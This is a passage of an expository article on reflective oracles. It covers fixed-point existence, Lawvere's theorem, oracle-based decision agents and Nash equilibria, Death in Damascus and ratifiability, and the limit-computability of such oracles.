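The other place is the threshold itself, where the oracle may give either answer. Suppose we took the question "Does M return 1 with probability greater than p?" literally and required the answer 0 at equality. For the liar at threshold 1/2, the new x would then be 1 if e is above 1/2 and 0 otherwise. As old values of e such as 0.51, 0.501 and 0.5001 approach 1/2, the new x stays at 1. But at exactly 1/2 the rule permits only 0, so the graph is no longer closed.

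The solution disappears too, because the oracle now has to give the same answer every time, and the liar makes that answer wrong by returning the opposite. Requiring the answer 1 at equality fails for the same reason. Letting the oracle choose either answer without randomizing also fails, because {0, 1} is not convex.

No single tie-breaking rule can work for all machines, because the right probability depends on the machine. A fair coin toss at every tie works for the liar at threshold 1/2, but for the liar at threshold 0.3, the oracle has to answer 1 in 70 percent of calls. With a fair coin, that liar would return 1 half the time, which is above 0.3, so there would be no tie and the oracle would have to answer 1 every time. For the machine that calls the oracle twice, the probability must be 1/√2. The proof leaves the probability open at ties, and the fixed point supplies a suitable value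 for each query.

### Choosing some of the answers in advance

Fallenstein and colleagues prove a slightly stronger theorem. Let O be any oracle, reflective or not, and let R be any set of queries. Then there is an oracle O′ that meets the reflective conditions for every query in R and answers every query outside R with the same probabilities as O. The proof needs one more rule, which sets the entry for each query outside R to the probability used by O. These entries are constants, so the images remain non-empty and convex and the graph remains closed.

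O′ may fail to be reflective outside R, even if O was reflective everywhere. Let A and B be two different machines that both return the oracle's answer to the query (B, 1/2). If O always answers 1 to this query, both machines always return 1, so O is right to answer 1 to (A, 1/2) too. Let R contain only (B, 1/2). The theorem allows O′ to always answer 0 to that query, which is also consistent. But then A always returns 0, while O′ still answers 1 to (A, 1/2).

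Wyeth and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring a closed set of machines, whose members call the oracle only about machines in the set. They start with an oracle that is reflective about all of these machines, then apply the theorem to every query about a machine outside the set. The new answers can't change how machines in the set behave, because those machines never receive them, so the resulting oracle is reflective on all queries. They compare this to extending a linearly independent set of vectors to a basis.

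The simplest example of a closed set is a single machine that runs forever on every input and never calls the oracle. Any output distribution is an acceptable completion for it, so for any probability distribution over sequences of symbols, even one that no ordinary program can compute, some reflective oracle assigns that distribution to this machine. Other machines can then recover the distribution by querying the oracle. No single oracle can do this for every distribution, because there are only countably many machines. When a set of queries is finite and closed and each machine makes a limited number of calls, Fallenstein and colleagues can obtain the oracle from Nash's theorem on finite games instead of Fan's fixed-point theorem.

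### More symbols and separate types

With more than two output symbols, each symbol has its own cutoff, and the cutoffs must add up to 1. Wyeth and colleagues build this requirement into the set of candidates by making each machine's eval entry a list of probabilities, one for each symbol, that add up to 1. These lists form a compact convex set. The one-step rules always produce valid lists, because a machine that halts with the symbol b gets the list with 1 for b and 0 for every other symbol, and the average of two valid lists is also valid. The rest of the proof applies to each symbol separately.

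Some applications also need different machines to have different output alphabets. An agent outputs actions, while its environment outputs observations, and each may contain predictions about the other. Wyeth and colleagues use one oracle for all the alphabets, because separate oracles wouldn't work when each has to answer questions about machines that call the other. They sort the symbols into types, such as actions and observations. The cutoffs must add up to 1 within each type, and the oracle treats a machine that outputs a symbol of the wrong type as failing to halt.

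### Lawvere's theorem

The liar is one of many diagonal arguments, whose common form F. William Lawvere identified in 1969. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (Higuchi, 2025) begins with the version for ordinary sets. Let X and Y be sets, and take a table with a row and a column for each member of X. The entry in row a and column x is a member of Y, written E(a, x), so each row is a function from X to Y. If every function from X to Y appears as a row, then every function g from Y to itself has a fixed point.

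To prove this, we apply g to the entries on the table's diagonal, which gives a new function h(x) = g(E(x, x)). By assumption, h appears as some row a, so E(a, x) = g(E(x, x)) for every x. Setting x = a gives E(a, a) = g(E(a, a)), so E(a, a) is a fixed point of g.

For ordinary sets, the theorem is mostly useful for showing that such tables don't exist. If Y has at least two members, some function on Y sends each member to a different one, so no table can list every function from X to Y. If Y is {0, 1} and g swaps 0 and 1, this gives Cantor's theorem that a set always has more subsets than members. The same argument shows that no computable table with 0 or 1 in every cell can list all the computable functions from the natural numbers to {0, 1}. Higuchi notes that the condition holds for ordinary sets only if X is non-empty and Y has exactly one member. Tables can exist in more cases if they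 have to list only certain functions, such as continuous ones.

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that every continuous function from the interval [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point, so Lawvere's theorem does not rule out a table of continuous functions into [0, 1]. In 2017, Scott Garrabrant asked whether such a table exists, a question that became known as the converse Lawvere problem. The problem is to find a topological space X and a continuous map from X onto the space of all continuous functions from X to [0, 1]. We can think of each point of X as an agent and its function as the agent's policy, which gives the probability that it takes a certain action when it meets a given agent. A solution would be a space of agents in which every continuous policy belongs to some agent.

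If we replaced [0, 1] with a circle, a continuous function would not need to have a fixed point, because rotating a circle moves every point. Lawvere's theorem doesn't guarantee one if a list of functions only comes close to every function. *Lawvere's fixed point theorem*, an entry in the online mathematics wiki nLab, describes a countable list of functions from the natural numbers to the circle that comes arbitrarily close to every such function, although rotations still have no fixed point.

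### A table built from a reflective oracle

*Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* (SamEisenstat, 2017) answers the question "in spirit" by replacing continuity with computability. For a fixed reflective oracle O, a function g from the natural numbers to [0, 1] is O-computable if some machine with access to O, given n, returns 1 with probability g(n) and 0 otherwise. The theorem is that some O-computable table f(i, n) has every O-computable function as one of its rows.

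The obvious table lists the probability that machine i returns 1 on input n, but some machines may never halt. The proof replaces each machine with one that always halts and returns each of 0 and 1 at least as often as the original. The new machine queries the oracle about the original at threshold 1/2 and flips a fair coin. On heads, it returns the oracle's answer. On tails, it moves to the half of the range of thresholds that contains the cutoff and repeats at the midpoint.

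Suppose the original machine has a cutoff of 0.3. The oracle answers 0 at threshold 1/2, so the new machine returns 0 in the first round with probability 1/2. In the second round the threshold is 0.25 and the answer is 1, so it returns 1 with probability 1/4. The probability of returning 1 adds up to 0.3 over all rounds. Each round has an even chance of being the last, so the machine halts with probability 1. If the original machine was already certain to return either 0 or 1, the probabilities of these two outputs add up to 1 and neither can increase, so its row in the table is unchanged.

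The usual diagonal argument now leads to a fixed point instead of a contradiction. The function 1 − f(n, n) is O-computable, so it appears as some row i. Then f(i, i) = 1 − f(i, i), so f(i, i) = 1/2, just as for the liar.

SamEisenstat also proves a stronger result, which combines this table with the recursion theorem. If an O-computable rule assigns a function to each number i, then for some i the assigned function is row i itself. When the rule assigns f(n, i), as a function of n, to each i, this gives a machine that responds to every machine n exactly as n responds to it. Assigning 1 − f(n, i) instead gives a machine that responds in the opposite way. When these two machines take each other as input, each returns 1 with probability 1/2.

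The table also gives a proof of Brouwer's theorem. Any continuous function on a finite-dimensional cube can be encoded in an oracle, and a reflective oracle built on top of that oracle yields a table to which Lawvere's argument applies. SamEisenstat acknowledges that this proof is circular, because the existence of reflective oracles was proved with a generalization of Brouwer's theorem. The original topological question was still open at the time.

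McCallum (2020), in *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere*, argues that the answer is no, because Lawvere's proof constructs its fixed point directly from the table, whereas a computable continuous function may have no computable fixed point. Such functions exist on a square. But on the interval [0, 1], Brouwer's theorem reduces to the intermediate value theorem, and every computable continuous function from the interval to itself has a computable fixed point. McCallum's proof requires a counterexample on the interval, so that step looks doubtful and the question may still be open.

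In *The Countable Reals*, Bauer and Hanson (2024) obtain a suitable table by changing the underlying logic. They construct a topos, a mathematical universe with its own internal logic, in which the natural numbers map onto the set of all infinite sequences of numbers from [0, 1]. Such a sequence is a function from the natural numbers to [0, 1], so this map is the table that Lawvere's theorem requires, and Brouwer's theorem follows immediately.

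Their construction starts from a sequence of real numbers that Joseph Miller discovered. The nth number in the sequence is the number that the nth oracle machine computes when it has access to the sequence, as long as the machine's result doesn't depend on how the sequence is encoded. Without that condition, a machine could use Cantor's method to compute a number missing from the sequence. The condition excludes Cantor's method because the method makes choices that depend on the encoding. Either the law of excluded middle or the axiom of countable choice would prove that the real numbers are uncountable, so both must fail in this topos.

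## How does an agent choose with the oracle, and why do several agents play a Nash equilibrium?

An agent with a reflective oracle can choose between two actions by making a single query. Fallenstein and colleagues build such an agent using causal decision theory, the rule that an agent should take the action whose causal consequences have the highest expected utility. Here, utility is a rational number from 0 to 1 that measures how much the agent values an outcome, and expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

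### One agent, one query

The world is a probabilistic oracle machine, W, which simulates everything that happens and returns a description of it. The agent's program, A, is part of W, and W may also contain other agents that use the same oracle. If the agent is unsure what the world is like, W first picks a hypothesis at random, using the agent's probabilities, and then runs it.

A second machine, V, gives the causal result of each action. It takes an action, 0 or 1, and runs the world with that action in place of the agent's output. For a robot in a simulated grid, for example, V would replace the signal leaving the robot's decision-making component and let the rest of the grid run as usual. To match the real world, V must give the same results as W when it runs on A's actual output.

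The agent can't estimate expected utilities by running V many times, because V may run other agents that are trying to run this one. Instead, it asks the oracle about a comparison machine, E. E is a program that runs V(1) once and V(0) once, looks up the utilities u(1) and u(0) of the two outcomes, and returns 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2.

The utilities differ by at most 1, so this is always a valid probability. The agent only asks the oracle whether E returns 1 with probability above 1/2, without running E itself, and then takes action 1 if the oracle answers 1 and action 0 if it answers 0.

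Suppose action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, and let utility be the number of dollars divided by 20. Then u(0) = 1 and u(1) = 0.75, so E returns 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375. This is below 1/2, so a reflective oracle must answer 0, and the agent takes the $20.

Now suppose the agent thinks there is a 30 percent chance that action 0 pays nothing. The expected utility of action 0 falls to 0.7, while that of action 1 is still 0.75. E now returns 1 with probability 0.525, so the agent takes action 1.

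In general, if U(1) and U(0) are the expected utilities of the two actions, E returns 1 with probability (U(1) − U(0) + 1)/2. This is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better, and below 1/2 exactly when action 0 is. A reflective oracle must answer 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, and an agent that maximizes expected utility must take the same actions. If the actions are equally good, both requirements allow any answer. So the agent maximizes expected utility if and only if the oracle is reflective on the query (E, 1/2). This is the first main theorem of the 2015 paper.

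The size of the difference doesn't matter. If action 1 is better by a billionth, the oracle still answers 1 every time. An agent that instead ran E repeatedly and counted the results would need on the order of a billion billion runs to detect the difference.

An agent with more than two actions compares action 0 with action 1, then the winner with action 2, and so on. Each comparison uses one query, so an agent with ten actions needs nine. If several actions tie for best, the oracle's random answers can produce a mixture of them. In rock-paper-scissors, the first comparison could select rock or paper with equal probability, and the second could select scissors over the winner with probability 1/3, which gives each action an overall probability of 1/3.

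### Several agents in one world

Fallenstein and colleagues model a world with several agents as a program, F, that takes one action from each agent and returns an outcome. Each agent has its own utilities and comparison machine. To test an action, an agent's comparison machine passes it to F along with the other agents' actions, which it gets by running their programs. Those programs refer to comparison machines that refer back to the first agent, but the recursion theorem allows programs to refer to each other in this way. Running them doesn't cause an infinite loop, because each agent's program makes one oracle call and stops.

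In Matching Pennies, let action 1 be heads, a win be worth 1 and a loss 0, and x and y again be the probabilities that the first and second players show heads. Heads is worth y to the first player and tails is worth 1 − y, so her comparison machine returns 1 with probability (y − (1 − y) + 1)/2 = y. By the same calculation, the second player's comparison machine returns 1 with probability 1 − x.

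The players do what the oracle answers, so x and y are also the probabilities that it answers 1 to their queries. The reflective conditions on the two queries are then the same as the players' best-reply rules, and the only solution is x = y = 1/2.

All the randomness in the two players' choices comes from the oracle. Neither player can tell which face the other will show, but each can use the correct probability of that face, and no prediction could offer more here.

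This holds in general, by the second main theorem. The agents' probabilities of taking action 1 form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on all of their queries. In this game, each agent's payoff for a combination of actions is its expected utility from the outcome that F returns.

The proof applies the first theorem to each agent. In a Nash equilibrium, a player gives positive probability only to actions that do best against the other players' strategies. When an agent's comparison machine runs the other agents' programs, their oracle calls are independent and have the same probabilities as in actual play, so the comparison uses each action's expected utility against the others' mixed strategies. By the first theorem, an agent always takes a best action if and only if the oracle is reflective on that agent's query. If the oracle is reflective on every agent's query,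 the agents therefore play a Nash equilibrium.

Reflective oracles exist, so there is always an oracle that makes such agents play an equilibrium. Conversely, every Nash equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs comes from some reflective oracle. We can construct this oracle by fixing the answers to the agents' queries at the equilibrium probabilities and making the oracle reflective on all other queries, as the theorem on choosing answers in advance allows. Because the agents are playing an equilibrium, the second theorem implies that the oracle is reflective on their queries too, although fixed answers can be wrong in general. If two players want only to make the same choice, different oracles can lead them to different equilibria, and the definition of a reflective oracle does not determine which one they play.

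### From games back to oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues also build games whose equilibria supply oracle answers. They turn the machine that calls the oracle twice on itself, and returns 1 unless both answers are 1, into a five-player game. The main player's probability of choosing 1 represents x, the probability that the oracle answers 1. The main player gets a payoff of 1/2 for choosing 0, and a payoff of 1 for choosing 1 unless two copy players both choose 1. The game has two copy players because the machine needs two independent answers and each player makes only one choice per game.

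If each copy player also chooses 1 with probability x, the main player's expected payoff from choosing 1 is 1 − x². The only equilibrium is where this equals 1/2, so x = 1/√2, as before.

The two remaining players make the copies match the main player. Each is the partner of one copy, which earns 1 if it makes the same choice as its partner. The partner earns 1 if its choice matches the main player's and differs from the copy's. If the copy and the main player chose 1 with different probabilities, one choice would be strictly better for the partner. The copy would then always make that choice too, and the partner would want to switch. So in equilibrium, the probabilities are equal.

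### Players as part of the world

Robert Stalnaker, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that games need no special concept of rationality, because other agents' acts are facts about an uncertain world, like chance events or natural disasters. The oracle construction treats opponents this way, and an equilibrium results because some parts of the agent's world choose by the same method as the agent.

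A single agent can face a similar problem if something in its world predicts its choice. In *Death in Damascus* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978), a man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him the next day. He flees to Aleppo, where Death had planned to meet him. Gibbard and Harper then suppose the man knows that Death chooses a city weeks ahead, using highly reliable predictions, and writes it in an appointment book. The man dies if and only if he is in that city on the day. Whichever city he expects to be in, he has reason to think the book lists it, so he would rather be in the other.

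In an oracle version, Death runs the man's program separately and waits in whichever city that run selects. Let action 1 be leaving for Aleppo, let x be the probability of leaving, and let life be worth 1 and death 0. When V tries out an action, it replaces the man's output but not the output of Death's separate run, because the man's choice doesn't cause an entry that Death made weeks ago. (Whether an agent should hold predictions fixed in this way is the main dispute in Newcomb's problem, a related puzzle about a predictor who rewards people for leaving money behind.)

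The oracle answers 1 to a query about the comparison machine with some probability x. Leaving saves the man if Death waits in Damascus, which has probability 1 − x, and staying saves him with probability x. The comparison machine therefore returns 1 with probability 1 − x. This is the liar at threshold 1/2, so x = 1/2, and the man leaves half the time and survives half the time.

Now suppose that life is worth 0.9 and that staying in Damascus adds 0.1 whether or not he survives. The expected utilities are

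- leaving: 0.9(1 − x)
- staying: 0.9x + 0.1.

The comparison machine returns 1 with probability 0.9(1 − x). If this were above 1/2, x would have to be 1 and the machine would never return 1. If it were below 1/2, x would have to be 0 and the machine would return 1 with probability 0.9. Both cases are contradictions, so 0.9(1 − x) = 1/2, which gives x = 4/9.

The man leaves with probability 4/9 and stays with probability 5/9, and each action has expected utility 1/2. He stays slightly more often because staying would otherwise be better, but this also makes Death slightly more likely to wait in Damascus, which cancels the advantage. His chance of survival is 2 × 4/9 × 5/9, or about 49 percent.

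### Ratification and deliberation

Philosophers had studied unstable choices like this long before reflective oracles. Richard Jeffrey proposed that a rational act should be ratifiable, which *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms, 1990) explains informally as optimal if chosen. James Joyce and Allan Gibbard later described a causal form, in which an action self-ratifies if it has the highest causal expected utility after the agent updates its beliefs on the evidence that it takes this action.

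Neither city passes this test in Death in Damascus, but tossing a coin does, as long as Death can't foresee how it lands. Fallenstein and colleagues make the same point about Matching Pennies between players who can predict each other, and say that their reflection principle imposes similar constraints. With the oracle, the probability x describes both the man's choice and Death's forecast of it. The reflective conditions make the two consistent, without the agent testing its options one at a time.

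If the man can only choose a city outright, whether he may choose either one depends on how strict the test is. Joyce (2009) distinguishes two principles about regret. The strong one forbids any choice that you know you will regret once you make it. The weak one forbids such a choice only if you have an alternative that you wouldn't regret. In Death in Damascus, the strong principle forbids both cities, and the weak one forbids neither.

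Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, allows mixed decisions to avoid foreseeable regret. In his example, from Andy Egan, Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing it is worth 10 to Johnny if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. He thinks he has only a 1 percent chance of being a psychopath, so pressing has an expected value of 8.9. But he also thinks that if he presses the button, there is a 90 percent chance that he is one. Once he decides to press it, the expected value becomes 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10 = −89, and he regrets his decision. If he decides not to press it, he concludes that he isn't a psychopath, and he regrets that decision too.

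Arntzenius's solution, which he credits largely to Brian Skyrms, is gradual deliberation. When pressing looks better, Johnny raises his probability of pressing only a little, adjusts his belief about being a psychopath to match, and calculates again. He stops when his rule no longer changes the probabilities. With these numbers, the two options have equal expected value when he gives pressing a probability of 10/99 and being a psychopath a probability of 1/11. (Arntzenius gives 10/110 and 9/110, apparently a slip, since pressing would then still have an expected value of 1.) An oracle agent reaches the same probability of pressing if the world runs its program separately and makes it a psychopath 90 percent of the time when that run presses the button.

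Arntzenius uses Brouwer's theorem to prove that such a stopping point exists. There are finitely many actions and situations, and he assumes that small changes in Johnny's beliefs before an update cause only small changes in his beliefs after it. An oracle agent violates this assumption because it switches completely from one action to the other as soon as the second becomes better. The proof for oracle agents therefore needs Kakutani's theorem, which covers set-valued maps and so allows any mixture of the two actions at the switching point.

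Both approaches rule out a predictor that responds sharply to exact probabilities, such as one that pays only people who are neither certain to act nor certain not to. Arntzenius argues that no physical system could do this if the laws of nature are continuous. In the oracle framework, no program can do it because programs receive only the oracle's answers, not its probabilities.

Deliberation needs stronger assumptions in games. According to Arntzenius, Skyrms's proof that deliberation ends in a Nash equilibrium requires all players to start with the same beliefs about everyone's actions, treat those actions as independent, and know one another's rules for updating. Otherwise, the players may settle on strategies from different equilibria. Oracle agents avoid this problem because they all consult the same oracle, which already answers according to one equilibrium.

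### Regret after the choice

A mixed decision still has to end in one act. Suppose the man follows the oracle's answer and sets out for Aleppo. If he then thinks Death foresaw this, he will wish he had stayed. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, calls this a serious objection and finds no adequate reply in Arntzenius or in a similar proposal by David Wallace.

In the oracle version, the man has no such regret. Death's run of the program calls the oracle independently, so the man learns nothing new about where Death is from the answer he receives. In the example with x = 4/9, Death still waits in Aleppo with probability 4/9, and both cities are still worth 1/2.

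However, this makes Death a poor predictor. His forecast is right with probability (4/9)² + (5/9)², or only about 51 percent. In Gibbard and Harper's story, the predictions are highly reliable, so the man's presence in a city is strong evidence that Death will be there. Plommer argues that the point of the story is that nobody can cheat Death, which requires Death to foresee where the man will actually go. If Death could foresee only the probabilities, the man could always get an even chance of escape by choosing at random.

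Plommer also argues that mixed decisions fail against a predictor who foresees the final act. In his example, a game show host puts $100 in whichever of two boxes he foresees that the contestant won't open, and box A pays an extra $10. Gradual deliberation ends with the contestant opening box A with probability 11/20. Each box then has an expected value of $55, and Arntzenius's method assigns the mixed decision their average, which is also $55. But the contestant never gets the $100. She gets $10 if she opens box A and nothing if she opens box B, so the mixed decision is worth $5.50. Opening either box for certain looks better, so the mixed decision isn't ratifiable.

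The average is correct only if the final choice is independent of what is in the boxes. Plommer illustrates the error with two pets who are brothers, either both cats or both dogs. A bet that the first pet is a cat can be fair, and so can a bet that it is a dog. But a gambler who must bet on "dog" whenever the second pet is a cat, and on "cat" whenever it is a dog, is certain to lose.

The 2015 framework can't represent a Death who foresees the man's actual oracle answer and would have missed him if he had chosen the other city. V must match the real world when it receives the man's real output. If he sometimes leaves and sometimes stays but always dies, V must return death for both cities, so switching would never save him. To make the other city safe, V's output would have to depend on which answer the man received, but V can only run his program again, which produces an independent answer.

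Arntzenius has another possible reply, based on his view of mixed decisions. He tentatively suggests that a mixed decision is just the probabilities an agent gives to its own acts at the end of deliberation. He argues against treating it as handing the choice to a random device, since people rarely have one, and if they did, every setting of it would be a further option. He admits that his suggestion is odd, since decision theory would then evaluate beliefs about acts instead of acts.

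The oracle agent has only two actions. It also has a random device, but it can't choose the device's probabilities, which are determined by the reflective conditions.

In *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz objects that a theory of choice should explain behavior and preferably show how to build an ideal agent. He thinks of indecision as a real mental state that leads to one act or the other by chance. If Death can foresee the result, staying undecided means certain death, while choosing either city outright seems to offer a 50 percent chance of survival. But neither definite choice is ratifiable, so the problem has no stable solution.

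In a comment on the post, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow replied that Brouwer's theorem guarantees an equilibrium even if indecision counts as a third option that always leads to death. That equilibrium gives indecision a probability of 0 and each city a probability of 1/2, which looks like being undecided. The theory would then both require and forbid the same state, so Gallow concluded that its supporters shouldn't treat indecision as an option. Schwarz agreed, but maintained that a theory that recommends indecision must take the disadvantages of indecision into account.

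In 2012, Joyce defended a different use of deliberation, which Plommer tentatively accepts. On this view, an agent shouldn't commit to an act before considering all the available information about what its acts would cause, including what its own deliberation reveals. Once the options are equally good, the agent may take either one and doesn't have to carry out a mixed decision.

Schwarz also describes a case in which indecision is dangerous. Death predicts the man's acts correctly only 60 percent of the time, but Death's sister kills the man at once if he finishes deliberating unsure what he will do. Choosing a city outright would give him a 40 percent chance of survival.

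The oracle agent supplies the building instructions that Schwarz asks for, but it does badly in the following case. Suppose the sister runs the man's program a hundred times and kills him unless all the runs agree, while Death runs it once more and, 40 percent of the time, goes to the city that run didn't pick. The sister's runs are separate from the man's own choice, so the danger from her is the same in V whichever city he picks. He therefore still prefers whichever city Death is less likely to visit, and the only solution is x = 1/2. The hundred runs then almost never agree, so the man almost certainly dies.

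## Can a reflective oracle be computed?

The fixed-point theorem guarantees that a reflective oracle exists but doesn't provide a way to find its answers. For many finite sets of queries, a computer can find suitable answers by solving an ordinary game. No program can do this for all queries at once, but a program can produce guesses that converge to a reflective oracle.

### Turning queries into players

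Fallenstein and colleagues can turn a finite set of queries into a game if the machines in those queries call the oracle only on queries in the set and make at most a fixed number of calls, B.

A set of n queries becomes a game in which each player chooses 0 or 1. Each query gets one main player, B copies and B auxiliary players, so the game has n(2B + 1) players. The main player's probability of choosing 1 is the probability that the oracle answers 1. As in the earlier five-player example, the copies provide independent answers, and the auxiliary players (called partners there) force the copies to match the main player.

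Because each machine makes at most B calls, its probability of returning 1 is a polynomial in the oracle's answer probabilities. The main player for a query (M, p) gets a payoff of p if it chooses 0. If it chooses 1, its payoff is a sum with one part for each term of M's polynomial. If one term is −3x²y, for example, the player loses 3 whenever two copies for x and one copy for y all choose 1. The copies choose independently, so the expected payoff from choosing 1 equals the probability that M returns 1. In equilibrium, the main player must therefore choose 1 if this probability is above p and 0 if it is below p, as the reflective conditions require.

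The liar at threshold 1/2 calls the oracle once, about itself, so n = B = 1 and the game has three players. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, the liar's polynomial is 1 − x.

| Player | Payoff for choosing 0 | Payoff for choosing 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Main | 1/2 | 1 if the copy chooses 0, otherwise 0 |
| Copy | 1 if the auxiliary player chooses 0, otherwise 0 | 1 if the auxiliary player chooses 1, otherwise 0 |
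| Auxiliary | 1 if the main player chooses 0 and the copy 1, otherwise 0 | 1 if the main player chooses 1 and the copy 0, otherwise 0 |

The auxiliary player again forces the copy to choose 1 with the same probability x as the main player. The main player therefore expects a payoff of 1 − x from choosing 1 and 1/2 from choosing 0. By the same argument as for the liar, these payoffs must be equal, so x = 1/2.

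The number of players grows quickly. In Matching Pennies, each agent's comparison machine runs the opponent's program once for each of the two actions it tests, so it makes two oracle calls. With two queries and B = 2, the two-player game becomes a ten-player game.

Any method for finding Nash equilibria can now find the oracle's answers, so finding them is no harder than solving the game. But the game can be large. If each player has two actions, a full payoff table has 1,024 rows for ten players and more than a million for twenty, although the payoff formulas are usually much shorter.

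### How hard is it to find an equilibrium?

Nash's proof doesn't give an efficient method for finding an equilibrium, and such a method may not exist. Computer scientists measure the difficulty using a class of problems called PPAD, which Christos Papadimitriou introduced in the 1990s. A typical problem in the class gives one end of a path in a huge network of one-way paths, and a rule for finding the neighbors of any point. The task is to find another end. One must exist, but following the path could take exponentially many steps.

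In 2006, Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by switching strategies, is as hard as any problem in PPAD. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon proved that two-player games are just as hard. In 2007, Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis defined FIXP, the class of problems that reduce to finding a fixed point of a function built from arithmetic operations, maximum and minimum. Finding an exact equilibrium of a game with three or more players is among the hardest problems in FIXP.

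Finding oracle answers is also at least as hard as finding an equilibrium of the games that oracle agents play, because reflective answers to the agents' queries form such an equilibrium.

An approximate equilibrium may not give a reflective oracle. Suppose the main player and the copy in the liar's game choose 1 with probability 0.51 instead of 0.5. The main player could gain only about 0.005 by switching. But the liar would return 1 with probability 0.49, so a reflective oracle would have to answer 0 every time, while the oracle given by these probabilities answers 1 in 51 percent of calls.

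Rounding causes the same problem. For the machine that calls the oracle twice and returns 1 unless both answers are 1, the oracle must answer 1 with probability 1/√2. If we round this to 0.707, the machine returns 1 with probability 1 − 0.707², or about 0.50015, which is above 1/2, so the oracle would have to answer 1 every time. More decimal places wouldn't help, because 1/√2 is irrational. Two-player games with rational payoffs always have an equilibrium with rational probabilities, but the five-player game for this machine has no such equilibrium.

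A program can still represent the number exactly, as the positive solution of x² = 1/2. For any finite set of queries that meets the conditions, the requirements on the oracle are polynomial equations and inequalities. General algorithms for such systems, which go back to Tarski, can find a solution in this form. These algorithms always finish, though they can be extremely slow.

### Why no program can give all the answers

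The full set of queries is infinite, and many of the machines in those queries make an unlimited number of oracle calls or never halt. Leike and colleagues note that a diagonal argument shows no reflective oracle is computable.

No ordinary program can estimate to within 1/3, for every query, the probability that the oracle answers 1. If one could, we could write a machine D that runs this program on the query (D, 1/2), returns 0 if the estimate is above 1/2, and returns 1 otherwise. D flips no coins and never calls the oracle, so it always returns the same digit. If that digit is 1, the oracle must always answer 1 to this query, so the estimate is at least 2/3 and D returns 0, which is a contradiction. If the digit is 0, the oracle must always answer 0, so the estimate is at most 1/3 and D returns 1, which is also a contradiction.

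As with the earlier machine C, randomizing doesn't help the oracle, because D responds to the probability and not to a single answer. (The market algorithm for logical induction can be computed because it needs only approximate fixed points.)

### Guesses on a grid

No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues proved that at least one is limit-computable. This means that a program can produce, for each query, an endless series of guesses that converges to the oracle's probability of answering 1. The halting problem is a simpler example of something limit-computable. A program can guess that another program never halts, run it, and change the guess if it halts. The guess changes at most once and is eventually right, but while the other program is still running, nobody can be sure that the guess is final.

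To build the oracle, we first number all the queries. A k-partial oracle assigns each of the first k queries a probability that is a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ, so there are (2ᵏ + 1)ᵏ k-partial oracles. For k = 1, there are three, because the single query can have probability 0, 1/2 or 1. (Both papers on the construction give the number as two, apparently by mistake.) For k = 10, there are more than 10³⁰.

We can test a partial oracle by running each machine in the first k queries for at most k steps. When a machine makes a query to which the partial oracle gives probability v, the test answers 1 with probability v − 2⁻ᵏ and 0 with probability 1 − v − 2⁻ᵏ, replacing any negative value with 0, and otherwise stops the machine without output. The test also stops any machine that makes a query outside the first k. These rules can only make either output less likely, so the test gives lower bounds on the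 machine's chances of returning 1 and 0 under any full oracle that the partial oracle approximates.

The partial oracle fails the test if these lower bounds already break a reflective condition. It must assign probability 1 to a query if the machine's lower bound for returning 1 is above p, and probability 0 if the machine's lower bound for returning 0 is above 1 − p. The test always finishes because each machine runs for at most k steps, with finitely many coin flips and oracle answers to consider.

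For the liar at threshold 1/2, suppose k = 10 gives the machine enough time to finish and its query is among the first ten. The margin is 1/1024. If the partial oracle gives the query probability 0.75, the liar returns 0 with probability at least 0.749, which is above 1/2. The partial oracle would then have to give the query probability 0, so it fails the test. Only 511/1024, 512/1024 and 513/1024 pass the liar's part of the test. As k grows, the passing values get closer to 1/2.

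### Searching the tree

The partial oracles form a tree, with the k-partial oracles at level k. The children of a k-partial oracle are the (k + 1)-partial oracles whose probabilities differ from its own by at most 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ and which add a probability for the next query. After level k, a probability can therefore change by at most 2⁻ᵏ in total, so the probabilities converge along any infinite branch.

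The program moves from a partial oracle to any extension that passes the test. If none pass, it goes back a level and tries another option. The search can't run out of options, because at least one infinite branch passes every test. Rounding a reflective oracle's probabilities to the grid at each level gives such a branch. Each level has finitely many partial oracles, so the program returns to each level only finitely many times, and its choice there eventually stops changing.

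The remaining branch leads to a reflective oracle. If a machine returns 1 with probability above p, then the probability that it returns 1 within some finite number of steps is also above p, so its lower bound eventually rises above p. From then on, the test requires the oracle to answer 1. The same reasoning applies to 0.

Leike and colleagues call this a constructive proof that reflective oracles exist. The search is explicit, but the proof that it never runs out of options still assumes that a reflective oracle exists, which they take from the earlier fixed-point argument.

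Wyeth and colleagues correct the test's margin and extend the construction. The 2016 paper defines the test with a margin of 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾, but its proof that the lower bounds never fall along a branch uses 2⁻ᵏ, which the newer paper uses throughout. The newer paper also adds tests that require each output symbol to have a single cutoff and the cutoffs to add up to 1. For example, a partial oracle fails if it always answers 1 for symbol a at threshold 0.6, for b at 0.3 and for c at 0.2, because the three cutoffs must then add up to at least 1.1. With these tests, the search produces a limit-computable oracle for any finite alphabet.

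### Why the guesses never become certain

Suppose a machine runs some program and returns 1 if the program halts, and the search first tries probability 0 for the query about this machine at threshold 1/2. That guess can pass every test for a million levels. If the program then halts, the probability must be 1. By then the permitted changes are far too small to raise it from 0 to 1, so the search must go back to the level where the query first appeared and discard everything built on the wrong guess.

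The program's guesses eventually get as close to their final values as we like, but there is no general way to calculate how long we must run it. If a program could always determine when a guess was within 1/3 of its final value, the oracle would be computable, which the diagonal argument rules out. Leike and colleagues' claim that a computer can approximate their results arbitrarily closely is therefore true only in the limit.

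### What different oracles can compute

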